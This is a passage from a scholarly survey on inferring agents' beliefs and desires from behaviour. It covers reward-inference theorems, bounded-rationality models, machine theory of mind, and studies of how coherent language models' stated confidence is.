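2. A program that outputs the policy needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair, such as "want nothing and follow this policy".
3. So if K stands for complexity and c for the length of the additions, K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

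If the true pair takes a million bits to describe and the additions take a thousand, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,001,000 bits and may take far fewer. A similar argument applies to an agent with the opposite desires. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its negative, then −p(R) = p(−R), so −p applied to −R gives p(R), the observed policy. A short instruction converts either pair into the other, so describing a robot as loving coffee and getting lost in fog takes about as many bits as describing it as hating coffee and getting lost on clear days.

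The value of c depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair had the shortest description, but only if they already knew the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is usually much more complex than the degenerate ones, since it contains detailed information about how far each action falls short of the best. They have not proved this, but a near tie is enough to prevent simplicity from identifying the true pair. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not help. We could exclude the three degenerate pairs by requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, but mixtures of them would remain, such as one describing a robot that follows a fixed list on weekdays and wants exactly the turns it makes at weekends.

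The theorem rules out recovering an agent's desires from its policy alone, and the argument about complexity extends this to methods that add only a general preference for simplicity. Neither affects prediction, since every compatible pair of planner and reward function gives the same policy. But someone who wants to help the agent needs to know which pair is true. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever a helper does, some reward function compatible with the agent's behaviour would make the helper's loss at least half the worst possible. The interpreter needs a further assumption about the planner or the reward, but the theorem does not require that assumption to be perfect rationality.

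### What perfect rationality leaves open

Assuming perfect rationality would not be enough to fix the robot's beliefs and desires either. If the robot wants to make exactly the turns it makes, it is perfectly rational, because it always gets the highest possible reward. To prefer the explanation that it wants coffee and gets lost in fog, we have to assume something about what robots are likely to want, as Lewis did when he required that Karl desire what he ought to desire.

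Even with a fixed model of choice, some ambiguity remains. Inverse reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that infers rewards from behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, if the agent is noisily rational, it can recover the reward function up to a "potential", a quantity that depends only on the agent's state. For example, suppose we add five points to the robot's reward whenever it enters the town square and subtract five whenever it leaves. If all its journeys start and end elsewhere and it does not discount later rewards, the total for every route stays the same, and so does its behaviour.

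A perfectly rational agent can also reveal less about its desires than an irrational one. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone near a dangerous hole. If she is rational, she moves away from it whichever of two rewards she prefers. If she is too optimistic, she takes the risk and heads for the reward she prefers, so we learn which it is. Random mistakes can be informative too. If the robot always chooses coffee over tea, we learn that it prefers coffee but not by how much. If it chooses coffee 73% of the time and we know its β in the noisy model is 1, we can calculate that coffee is worth about one unit more. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on this randomness and excludes agents whose choices contain none.

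It also considers what happens when the interpreter gets β wrong. If she assumes β is 1 when it is really 2, she will think the robot's desires are twice as strong as they are but still rank them correctly. The resulting loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small error about the amount of noise does little harm. Systematic biases are more dangerous, because they can make an agent repeatedly choose what it wants less.

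### Specifying the biases in advance

If we know which systematic mistakes an agent might make, we can include them in the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) considered agents with false beliefs and agents that give in to temptation. In their main example, Alice sets off towards a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. She could have reached another branch of the same shop sooner, so her route was inefficient whether she wanted a doughnut or a vegetarian lunch.

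Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's route. An agent that discounts this way divides the value of an outcome by 1 + kd, where d is the delay in minutes and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, the cafe is worth 10 to Alice and a doughnut is worth 6. At the start, the cafe is five minutes away and the doughnut shop three, so their discounted values are 10/6 (about 1.7) and 6/4 (1.5), and she heads for the cafe. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth the full 6 and the cafe, two minutes away, is worth only 10/3 (about 3.3), so she now prefers the doughnut. A "naive" agent does not foresee this change, while a "sophisticated" agent does and may take a longer route to avoid the shop.

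Evans and colleagues gave a program a range of possible agents with different beliefs, desires, and levels of impatience and noise. The program used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each, given the observed route. In one test, an agent went to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the cafe, because temptation could explain the visits to the shop. A program that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the visit to the cafe as noise.

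Of the 50 people who judged the same three journeys, 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, which is too close to an even split to strongly support the program's answer. Other people explained Alice's route in their own words, knowing nothing else about her. Some suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch, some that she liked the farther one better, and some that she gave in to temptation. We gave the same kinds of explanation for the robot at the fork. Both the people and the program found temptation less likely than a false belief or a preference for the farther branch. A separate group, who knew that Alice's beliefs were accurate and had seen evidence that she preferred the cafe, rated temptation highest.

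The method lets an interpreter drop the assumption of perfect rationality without allowing every possible planner. All the agents in the program's range still tend to choose what seems best to them at the time, and the interpreter can recover only the biases that she included. Agreement with human judges does not show that the program is right, either. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people can agree about one another's motives only because they share assumptions that they did not learn from observation.

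### Learning the biases from behaviour

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid specifying the biases by training a neural network to imitate the agent's planner. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar situations. This assumption is not enough, because an agent that consistently seeks coffee might want it, or might hate it and consistently make the worst choice. So they tested two additional assumptions. In the first, the interpreter knows what the agent wants in some tasks, trains the network on those tasks and uses it to infer the agent's desires in the rest. In the second, she assumes that the agent is close to optimal. She first trains the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusts the network and her estimate of the agent's desires together until they fit its behaviour.

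The experiments simulated twelve agents on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. One agent was optimal, five had biases such as overconfidence or short-sightedness, and the other six were noisy versions of these. The researchers scored the desires each method inferred by how much of the available reward a perfect planner would obtain by acting on them. They also rearranged the walls and tested how often each method predicted the agent's next move.

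| Interpreter's method | Reward obtained, average over the twelve agents | Moves predicted correctly, optimal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| Assume a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Start from a perfect planner and adjust | 86.4% | 63.6% |
| Learn planner and rewards together from scratch | 2.6% | 72.4% |

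The network that learned everything from scratch predicted the agent best and learned almost nothing about what it wanted. The same was true for the biased agents. This is the result that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect, because many combinations of planner and reward predict the same moves. Starting from a perfect planner directs the search towards sensible combinations, even though the final planner is not perfect. (All the methods missed many moves partly because several moves were often equally good.)

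Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the biases was smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. When they replaced the network with an exact planner, they recovered 98.1% of the reward for the optimal agent, compared with 86% to 89% for the learned planners. Their full results are less favourable to the exact planner, which averaged only 71.9% over all twelve agents. It did well on the biased agents that made no random errors, but it obtained less than 9% on two of the noisy agents and about 48% on two more. The simulations are also simple, and real people may have different biases in different tasks.

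When the interpreter knows some of the rewards, she does not have to assume that the agent is nearly rational. If she knows that a robot wants coffee this week and it always walks towards the tea, she can learn that it chooses badly and use this to infer what it wants next week. We usually know what a person wants only because we have already treated them as sensible, but an engineer may be able to set a simple robot's goal herself. Machine-learning researchers still use this approach. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn how to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without modelling the planner. One reason it gives is that inference can go badly wrong even when the interpreter's model of the planner is only slightly mistaken.

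All these methods treat the agent's way of acting as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies agents that are still learning to act well, whose early choices may be a poor guide to what they want. An interpreter can also accept that behaviour does not settle what an agent believes and wants. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers all the models of the world that an agent might have, given what it has done, and examines which actions it might take in new conditions. For the robot at the fork, the interpreter would keep both "it wants coffee" and "it wants tea and misreads the stalls", and allow that it might go either way once somebody puts up clearer signs.

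### Measuring incoherent degrees of belief

Philosophers and economists also infer beliefs and desires together from how an agent ranks gambles. A representation theorem states conditions under which these rankings determine the agent's degrees of belief and the values it gives to outcomes. The standard theorems assume that the agent obeys the probability axioms and always maximises expected utility. Elliott (2017) proved a theorem with weaker conditions in *A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents*.

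The method, which Elliott adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, has three stages. Suppose the robot prefers coffee to tea.

1. The interpreter finds a proposition that the robot considers as likely as not. If it is indifferent between getting coffee on heads and tea on tails, and getting tea on heads and coffee on tails, its degree of belief in heads is ½.
2. She uses such coin tosses to measure values. If the robot is indifferent between juice for certain and a toss for coffee or tea, juice is halfway between them. With coffee at 1 and tea at 0, juice is worth 0.5.
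3. She offers coffee if the drawbridge is up and tea if it is down. Writing Cr(P) for the robot's degree of belief that the drawbridge is up, she calculates

Cr(P) = [U(gamble) − U(tea)] / [U(coffee) − U(tea)].

If the gamble is worth 0.75 to the robot, its degree of belief that the drawbridge is up is 0.75. The theorem still allows it to have a degree of belief of only 0.25 that the drawbridge is up *or* a barge is passing, although the first claim entails the second. The robot may even be uncertain of a logical truth. But its degrees of belief in a proposition and in its negation must still add up to 1.

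Elliott also keeps several other conditions:

- The agent can rank all the outcomes and gambles in a limited set, and its ranking has no circles.
- It values those gambles by expected utility, so its degree of belief in a proposition is the same whichever prizes the interpreter uses.
- It treats two propositions alike if it believes that they are equivalent.
- The interpreter knows in advance which propositions the agent has opinions about.

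These conditions are far weaker than perfect rationality, because they allow the agent to be incoherent and to choose badly outside the limited set. They are still demanding, and Elliott doubts that ordinary people can rank every pair of outcomes. He also does not think that preferences fully determine beliefs, since beliefs depend on perception and reasoning too. Neth's *Better Foundations for Subjective Probability* (2023) later proved another theorem for partly irrational agents, again using weak assumptions about rationality.

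Elliott starts from preferences, which he treats as mental states that cause choices. An interpreter who observes only choices must therefore assume that they express what the agent prefers. If the robot always takes the option it likes less, she will get its desires backwards but its degrees of belief right. Reversing the preferences changes the sign of every value, so the calculation becomes (−0.75 − 0) / (−1 − 0), which is still 0.75. She could still be wrong about the beliefs of a robot that follows a fixed list of choices, because those choices might satisfy all the conditions even if the robot had no beliefs about the drawbridge.

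### Looking inside the agent

With an artificial agent, we can often look for evidence in its program. Armstrong and Mindermann's example is a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and decides to stay in the game. She may want to win money and expect to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, by losing to him, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Staying in fits both explanations, but each implies a different program. The first program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above a half, while the second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below a half.

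Reading the program settles the question only if its variable names mean what they appear to mean. Suppose a variable called "chance of winning" actually represents her chance of losing. If the program stays in when this number is high, she wants to lose. To find out what the number represents, we have to see whether it rises when her cards improve. We are then relying on a connection between belief and evidence, as Davidson's interpreter did when she noticed that Kurt says "Es regnet" when it rains.

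Inspecting the robot can still rule out many explanations of its turn at the fork. Suppose an engineer finds a goal entry marked "coffee" and a map entry that puts coffee on the left. She changes the goal to "tea", and the robot turns right, so it is not following a fixed list of turns regardless of its goal. She then moves the stalls, and the map entry changes to match, which supports reading it as a belief about where the coffee is. She has to assume that the robot's beliefs roughly follow what its camera shows, but not that it believes everything that follows from its beliefs or always takes the best action.

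However, no inspection can rule out that the robot has the opposite desires. Suppose the program gives each path a number and chooses the path with the highest. We can describe this code as measuring how much the robot wants to take each path and picking the best, or as measuring how much it dislikes each path and picking the worst. We choose "wants" because we ordinarily call a state that regularly steers an agent towards something a desire for it. This is a very weak assumption of rationality, and it seems to be part of the concept of desire rather than something we could discover about a particular robot.

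Language models' beliefs are harder to identify because nobody has labelled the models' internal states, so researchers have to use probes. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence condition, it counts against a probe if it classifies a sentence and its negation as both true or both false. This is a fault in the probe only if we expect the model's beliefs to be at least roughly coherent, so using the condition to test whether a probe has found a belief still requires assuming some rationality.

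Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes also depend too much on the researcher's choice of concepts. Some language models can predict legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves, and researchers have used probes to find a representation of the board inside them. But the results differ greatly depending on whether the researcher labels each square by the colour of its piece or by whether the piece belongs to the player whose turn it is. Likewise, a probe trained to recognise true sentences may instead be detecting sentences that experts widely believe, since the two groups largely overlap.

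Friedman and Duede also doubt that current probes can distinguish belief from what Bratman called acceptance, which means treating a claim as settled when deciding how to act. A builder who is almost sure that a beam will hold may plan as if it won't, because a mistake would be so serious. He accepts that the beam is weak without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with his other plans, but the stakes can change what he accepts, whereas his beliefs should depend only on the evidence. To tell which state a model is in, a researcher has to vary the stakes and the evidence separately and see how the model behaves.

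## How well rational and bounded models predict agents

An observer who only wants to predict an agent's next action can ignore the differences between explanations that predict the same actions. She has reason to assume perfect rationality only if it makes her predictions more accurate. Researchers have compared near-rational models with models of agents that plan only a little way ahead, and have built neural networks that learn to predict agents without assuming they are rational. Some of these studies measure how often a model correctly predicts the agent's next move or identifies its goal. Others compare the model's judgements with those of people watching the same agent.

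### What people expect of a moving dot

In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) told sixteen volunteers they were watching intelligent aliens. Each alien was a dot that moved across a grid towards one of three goals, A, B or C, past a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. The film stopped partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was. When the dot went round a wall that had a gap, they rated B less likely, because the quickest way to B was through the gap.

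The researchers tried to reproduce these ratings with programs that reason backwards from actions to goals by Bayes' rule:

P(goal given actions) ∝ P(actions given goal) × P(goal).

A noisily rational planner supplied the first factor on the right. The programs differed in which goals an alien could have. The table gives the correlation between each program's judgements and the volunteers', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

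| What the program assumes about goals | Judging the current goal | Judging an earlier goal in hindsight | Predicting the path from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Whatever the latest step points towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

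For the last column, 23 volunteers saw complete journeys and then judged which of two paths the same alien would take from a different starting point. If it had made the same detour several times, they expected it to do so again. The program that allowed for stops predicted this too. The program that allowed for changing goals treated each detour as a change of goal, so it predicted further changes at random.

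All four programs assume that the alien heads fairly efficiently for its current goal. Even the last does, because it is a special case of the second in which the goal can change after every step. The experiments therefore compare ideas about goals and do not test the assumption of rationality. The dots also had no goals, since the researchers had drawn their paths. The results support Dennett's description of how people interpret an agent, at least in simple mazes, but they are not evidence that agents behave as people expect.

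An agent's apparent rationality also depends on which goals the observer considers. In the first experiment, the fixed-goal program fitted the ratings best with a β of 0.5, and the changing-goal program with a β of 2. If two actions differ in value by 1, an agent with a β of 0.5 picks the better one 62% of the time, and an agent with a β of 2 picks it 88% of the time. The fixed-goal program had to treat a turn in the path as a mistake, whereas the changing-goal program could treat it as a sensible response to a new goal.

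### Planners that stop early

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann et al., 2020) studies artificial agents that fail because they don't plan far enough ahead. In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key works only once. The agent uses its first key on the nearest door and gets stuck, although it could have reached the gem by collecting two other keys first. A perfect planner that wanted the blue gem would never have done this, so an observer who assumed perfect planning would have to conclude that the agent wanted something else.

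In their model, the agent examines situations up to a preset limit, follows the most promising partial plan it has found, and then plans again. An observing program keeps many hypotheses about the agent, each combining a goal with a partial plan. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move.

The researchers compared this program with two noisily rational ones, which had to work out the value of each action for every goal the agent might have. The largest task, an attack on computer servers, had about 10³⁰ possible situations. That was too many to go through, so one rational program sampled them at random. The researchers gave the other an unfair advantage by showing it the situations on the agent's path in advance. The table shows how often each program ranked the true goal first when the agent was three quarters of the way along its path.

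| Task | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Rational, random sampling | Rational, path known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Attacking servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The rational program with random sampling won easily in the taxi task, which has only 125 situations. In the gem and server tasks it did no better than guessing, because it could not finish its calculations. This failure shows how much computation perfect planning takes, but not that it describes the agents badly. When the researchers removed most of that difficulty by revealing the path, the rational program beat the bounded one in all four tasks. But it was slower to recognise the goal, and a quarter of the way through the journey the bounded program was ahead in every task except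 the attack on servers.

The bounded program had its own advantage, because some of the journeys came from perfect planners and the rest came from planners of exactly the kind it assumed. On journeys from perfect planners alone, it still identified 80% of the goals in both the gem task and the word task, so assuming a limit on planning did little harm when the agent had none.

The study weakens one of the practical arguments for perfect rationality. Newell's observer doesn't know how the agent thinks, so she assumes that it finds whatever it needs. But to predict such an agent, she has to solve its problem completely, once for every goal it might have. In the gem task, the rational program with random sampling computed for 3,326 seconds before the agent moved, while the bounded program computed for 3.3 seconds.

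Human observers also seem to allow for limited planning. Eight volunteers judged the goals of agents on ten journeys in the gem maze. Their judgements correlated at 0.89 with the bounded program's, but only at 0.51 with those of the rational program that was given the path. When an agent turned back to fetch a key it had missed, the volunteers quickly changed their minds about which gem it was seeking. The rational program was slower to update because it treated the agent's return as a series of random slips. The sample is small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

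### Estimating how far an agent looks ahead

The bounded program in that study knew the typical size of the agents' limits in advance. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, estimated the limit from behaviour. If *d* is how far the agent searches, the probability that it takes action *a* is

Pr(a) = Σ_d p(d) × Pr(a given d),

where p(d) is the probability that the agent searches to depth *d* on a given occasion. The observer adjusts these probabilities, and her estimate of what the agent wants, until the model fits the actions she has seen. She doesn't need a separate calculation for each depth, because a search to depth 20 passes through all the shallower depths on the way.

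The estimate, like the depth in Jago's fan models, can be used to predict new cases. Suppose the delivery robot finds a shortcut that takes two turns but misses one that takes four, and an observer thinks it looks one, three or five turns ahead. Only a depth of three fits both results. She can now predict that the robot will find other shortcuts of up to three turns and miss those of five. A noisily rational model would give the robot the same chance of finding either kind if both saved the same number of minutes.

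Jacob and his co-authors first tried the method on five artificial agents in a maze, each searching 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. They tested how well different models predicted the agents' next moves in positions not used for fitting. The model that estimated each agent's search depth was right 44% of the time, against 20% for a noisy-rationality model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps. It also recovered the five depths almost perfectly, while the noisy-rationality model did not clearly distinguish the agents.

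Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that the test conditions were ideal, because their own model had generated the agents' moves. The rival models also did suspiciously badly. The noisy model did worse than picking one of the four directions at random, which would be right 25% of the time on average. Its estimates of the agents' goals were probably wrong, and a better-fitted version might have done better.

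Agents can be bounded in other ways than stopping a search early. In *(Ir)rationality in AI*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) distinguish several, including Herbert Simon's idea that an agent accepts the first option that is good enough. Such a robot might take a slow route even though it could easily have found a faster one. An observer who attributed this to a shallow search would underestimate the robot on the next problem. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also point out that existing methods of predicting other agents often depend on restrictive assumptions, which require the observer to already know something about the agent.

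### Networks that learn to predict

Another approach is to have a neural network learn how agents behave. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet et al., 2018) describes one such network, ToMnet. One part summarises an agent's past journeys, a second summarises its current journey so far, and a third uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do next. The researchers trained ToMnet on many agents so that it would learn what they had in common and need only a few observations to adapt to a new one. They did not build in any assumption that the agents were rational.

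The first agents moved at random on a small grid, each with its own fixed habits, such as usually going left. A network trained on 1,000 of them made predictions close to the best possible from the evidence it had. It did worse on types of agent it had not been trained on. The next agents planned perfectly and wanted one of four coloured objects. The network could predict where one of these agents would go in a new maze after seeing a single past journey. Some agents were penalised so heavily for moving that they usually took the nearest object, and the network learned to recognise them as well.

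The researchers then trained 240 agents by trial and error, and used half to train the network and half to test it. A third of the agents were blind, a third could see the squares around them but had no memory, and the rest had both sight and memory. The network learned to tell the three kinds apart from their behaviour. It also separated the agents without memory into some that explored the maze by keeping to the wall on their left and others that kept to the wall on their right, a difference the researchers had not known about. Following a wall is a sensible strategy for an agent that can't remember where it has been, but if both directions work equally well, an observer who assumes the agent is rational still has to watch it to learn which wall it follows.

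In the best-known experiment, an agent saw the object it wanted, then had to walk to another square before coming back for it. As the agent reached that square, the objects sometimes changed places. The agent was much less likely to turn back towards the old location if the change happened within its view, but turned back as before if it happened out of view. The network had information about the whole maze, but it correctly predicted that an agent which had not seen the change would act as if nothing had moved, even when the network's training had included no such changes. However, it did not learn exactly how far the agents could see, and wrongly predicted that some distant changes would affect them.

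An observer who knew how far the agent could see could make this prediction without any training. She would assume that the agent believed the object was still in its old place and would act sensibly on that belief. The network inferred the limits of the agents' sight from their behaviour, which is more impressive, but it needed many similar agents to do so.

The original network also could not output an agent's beliefs. To add this, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the agents to state where they thought each object was, then trained the network to predict those statements. The agents' statements did not affect their movements, although both came from the same internal state. The researchers doubted that the method would work outside such simple mazes, because an observer rarely has correct reports of what others believe and nobody could list every belief in advance.

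The ToMnet study did not compare its network with a model that assumed rational planning, so it can't show which predicts better. In the closest comparison, by Shah and his co-authors, the network that learned everything from scratch predicted best. Later versions of ToMnet added more structure. According to *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023), one of them, ToMnet+, first infers an agent's social network from its past journeys and then predicts where it wants to go with more than 80% accuracy.

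A more recent approach replaces the network's hidden summaries with readable programs. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), Kunal Jha and colleagues have a language model write short programs that might have produced an agent's behaviour, such as "wait for the green light, then go", and weight each program by how well it fits that behaviour. They report that this predicts behaviour better than imitating the agent's past actions or asking a language model directly. The programs describe routines and contain no beliefs or desires.

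### Predicting people

Jacob and his co-authors also applied their method to records of human behaviour, where it did only slightly better than its rivals or no better. In one game, a speaker sees three colours and describes one so that a listener can pick it out. She might call a purple patch "blue" if another patch is a more typical purple. The models had to identify the colour she meant. A model that used only the literal meaning of her words was right 83.3% of the time. When the researchers grouped players by skill, estimating how many steps of reasoning they used raised this to 84.0%, and modelling random noise instead raised it to 83.9%. When they grouped rounds by difficulty, the noise model was right 83.5% of the time and the reasoning-steps model 82.7%.

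In chess, a network trained to imitate human players predicted 42.1% of their moves. Adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.6%, and estimating the amount for each group of players raised it to 44.2%, about two percentage points above imitation alone. The strongest competing model, which also used search but varied how closely it followed the network's first guess at a human move, scored 43.8%. The comparison included no model based on perfect play or noisy rationality, so it doesn't show how well those assumptions predict human chess moves.

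The search estimates still carried information that the accuracy scores do not show. They rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available per move, as we would expect if they measured how much people think. The rival model's corresponding estimates changed in a similar but weaker way.

In a small test by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, five people completed thirty journeys each. The bounded model, which assumed limited planning, identified 79% of their goals in the gem maze and 73% in the word task, although it had no information about how these people planned. The researchers reported no comparable figures for a rational model, so the test shows only that the bounded model works fairly well on people.

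Language models learn about human behaviour mostly from text, and they may learn to expect people to be more rational than they are. Ryan Liu and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), using a large collection of people's choices between gambles. For example, one choice might be between £10 for certain and a coin toss for £24 or nothing. The toss is worth £12 on average, but many people prefer the £10. When the models predicted or simulated such choices, their answers were closer to maximising expected value than to what people had chosen.

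The researchers also asked the models to use people's choices to infer what they wanted. The models agreed closely with human judges, who also tend to treat other people as rational. The models had apparently learned how people explain each other's choices better than how people make them. This fits the experiments with the moving dots, and it is a reason not to treat agreement with human observers as evidence of accuracy.

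Liu's team tested models that were current in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, so the finding may not hold for the newer models in use in 2026. Further training can make a language model better at predicting people. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues trained a language model on more than ten million choices from 160 psychological experiments. It predicted the choices of new participants better than psychologists' existing models in almost every experiment.

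### Which predictor suits which agent

Near-rational models do best when the agent can solve its problem and one action is clearly better than the others. Their advantage is greatest in new situations, as in Dennett's example of the mouse and the moved bar. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) used a near-rational model to predict what an agent would do after its surroundings changed.

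None of the near-rational models in these studies assumed that the agent always takes the best action, so the comparisons don't test the assumption of perfect rationality.

When a problem is too hard for an agent, a bounded model can predict where the agent will fail, but only if the model includes the right limit. The delivery robot with the faulty planner, for example, would choose the shorter route however many routes it examined, so estimating the depth of its search would not help. A neural network trained on enough of the robot's journeys could learn this pattern without anyone anticipating it. The network would probably be less useful after an engineer repaired the planner, because its training data would include no journeys by the repaired robot.

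A learned predictor that ascribes no beliefs is also less useful to someone who wants to change what the agent does. Suppose such a predictor correctly predicts that the robot will take the stone bridge tomorrow, although the drawbridge will be down and would be quicker. If the robot believes that the drawbridge will be up, the engineer should send it a message. If it knows that the drawbridge will be down but plans badly, she should repair its planner. The prediction is the same in both cases, so she needs to know what the robot believes to choose the right fix.

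## What language models show about belief without full coherence

People talk every day about what chatbots think and know, and researchers can test these claims in ways that they can't with a person. They can ask a language model the same question in twenty separate conversations, and it won't remember its earlier answers. Such experiments have found incoherence in every model tested, though the amount varies greatly with the model and the test. This raises the question of how much incoherence a system can show before ascribing beliefs to it stops being useful.

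### Stated confidence and action

*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models' confidence with their actions. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper measured confidence by asking the model for a number, sampling several answers, or reading off the probability the model gave to its answer as the next piece of text.

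In the first experiment, each model had $100 to bet on a market. As a warm-up, the market gave a fair coin a 25% chance of landing heads. A dollar bet on heads would return $4 if it won, or $2 on average, so a bettor trying to maximize expected winnings should stake everything on heads. GPT-4o and both Gemini models always made the ideal bet, and only Gemma ever chose the wrong side.

The models did much worse on real questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, although the researchers told them to bet in line with their beliefs. No model bet in line with its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models were often more likely to bet against it than with it. Deference to the market price can't explain this. Suppose a model gives an event a 70% chance and the market gives it 40%. If the model lowers its estimate to 50% after seeing the market price, "yes" is still the better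 bet, because "no" becomes better only if the estimate falls below 40%.

Some of the failures might come from models backing the likelier outcome regardless of the market's odds. If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet "no" even though its own estimate is above 50%. The coin toss couldn't reveal this mistake because neither side of a fair coin is likelier. The bets did follow some pattern, as their directions had a correlation of about 90% between two versions of the test that differed in how the models should value their winnings.

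Models' actions matched their confidence more closely in the other two experiments. In one, models answered trivia questions and could use a reliable search tool when unsure. They generally searched more when they were less confident, but the relationship was moderate, and close to zero for some models and measures. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. Models tended to defend the answers they were confident of and give up the rest, and GPT-4o and its smaller version did so most reliably.

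A model's confidence can also be accurate without guiding what it does. Confidence is calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the claims given 70% confidence turn out to be true. Across the experiments, the average correlation between a model's consistency and its calibration was only 0.17. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses nine, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The models' stated confidence was often informative enough to decide when to abstain, but they kept answering anyway.

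Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer a question, report their confidence and then decide whether to commit the answer to a user. The reported confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right. A model's reported confidence may therefore help predict what the model does next even if it is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy.

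### Testing a stated belief without knowing the goal

To say which bet was best, Pal and colleagues had to assume that the models were pursuing the goal in their instructions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test that works without knowing what a model wants. They define a near-rational agent as one that chooses the probabilities q of its actions to maximise

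Σₐ qₐ × EU(a) − C(q),

where EU(a) is the expected utility of action a according to the agent's own beliefs, and C is a penalty that makes the agent spread its choices instead of always taking the best action. One choice of C gives the noisily rational agent. Without the penalty, the agent would be a perfect chooser.

The definition allows utility to depend on the action and the state of the world, but not on the evidence the agent has seen. Without this restriction, an agent might want to respond to each piece of evidence exactly as it does, like Armstrong and Mindermann's robot that wants to make exactly the turns it makes. No behaviour could then count against any belief we ascribed to the agent.

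Yamin and his co-authors derived two conditions that a stated probability must meet to be the agent's real degree of belief. The first is that once we know the stated probability, knowing the agent's action as well should not help us predict the truth. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of having a disease but recommends treatment for only fifty. If 40% of those fifty have the disease and only 20% of the others do, the model has picked out the patients who were more likely to have it. It can't have done so from a belief that was the same for all of them, so its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out.

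An agent that reported random numbers and took random actions would also meet this condition, because its actions would contain no information about any patient. The second condition excludes such an agent. It requires that, as the agent's stated probability of disease rises, the agent must move towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient has the disease.

Yamin and colleagues tested models on diagnosis tasks in four medical settings, asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations. They found that the decisions contained information about the patients that the stated probabilities omitted. They could therefore reject the hypothesis that the models were near-rational agents that believed exactly what they reported, but the discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

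### Measuring how far probabilities are from coherent

The traditional way to expose incoherent degrees of belief is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but that together lose it money whatever happens. The robot that gives 0.7 to "the drawbridge is up" and 0.5 to "the drawbridge is down" will pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if the bridge is up and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is down. It has then spent £1.20 on tickets that together will pay exactly £1.

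*Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies this test to forecasts about shares. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions for each of 100 combinations of a share and a day. A bettor could have made a guaranteed profit of at least 0.1% of the money staked in 48 of the 100 cases, and at least 1% in six. The average guaranteed profit was about 0.2%, compared with about 17% for the robot's two tickets. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.005%. The model was therefore slightly incoherent, and the degree of incoherence varied across the 15 models in the study.

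*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes a more lenient standard that considers only bettors with limited computing power. A bettor that can't work out whether a theorem is true can't exploit an agent for being unsure of it. This standard would count easy mistakes against a model but excuse it for missing consequences too hard for the bettor to find, much as Cherniak excused people.

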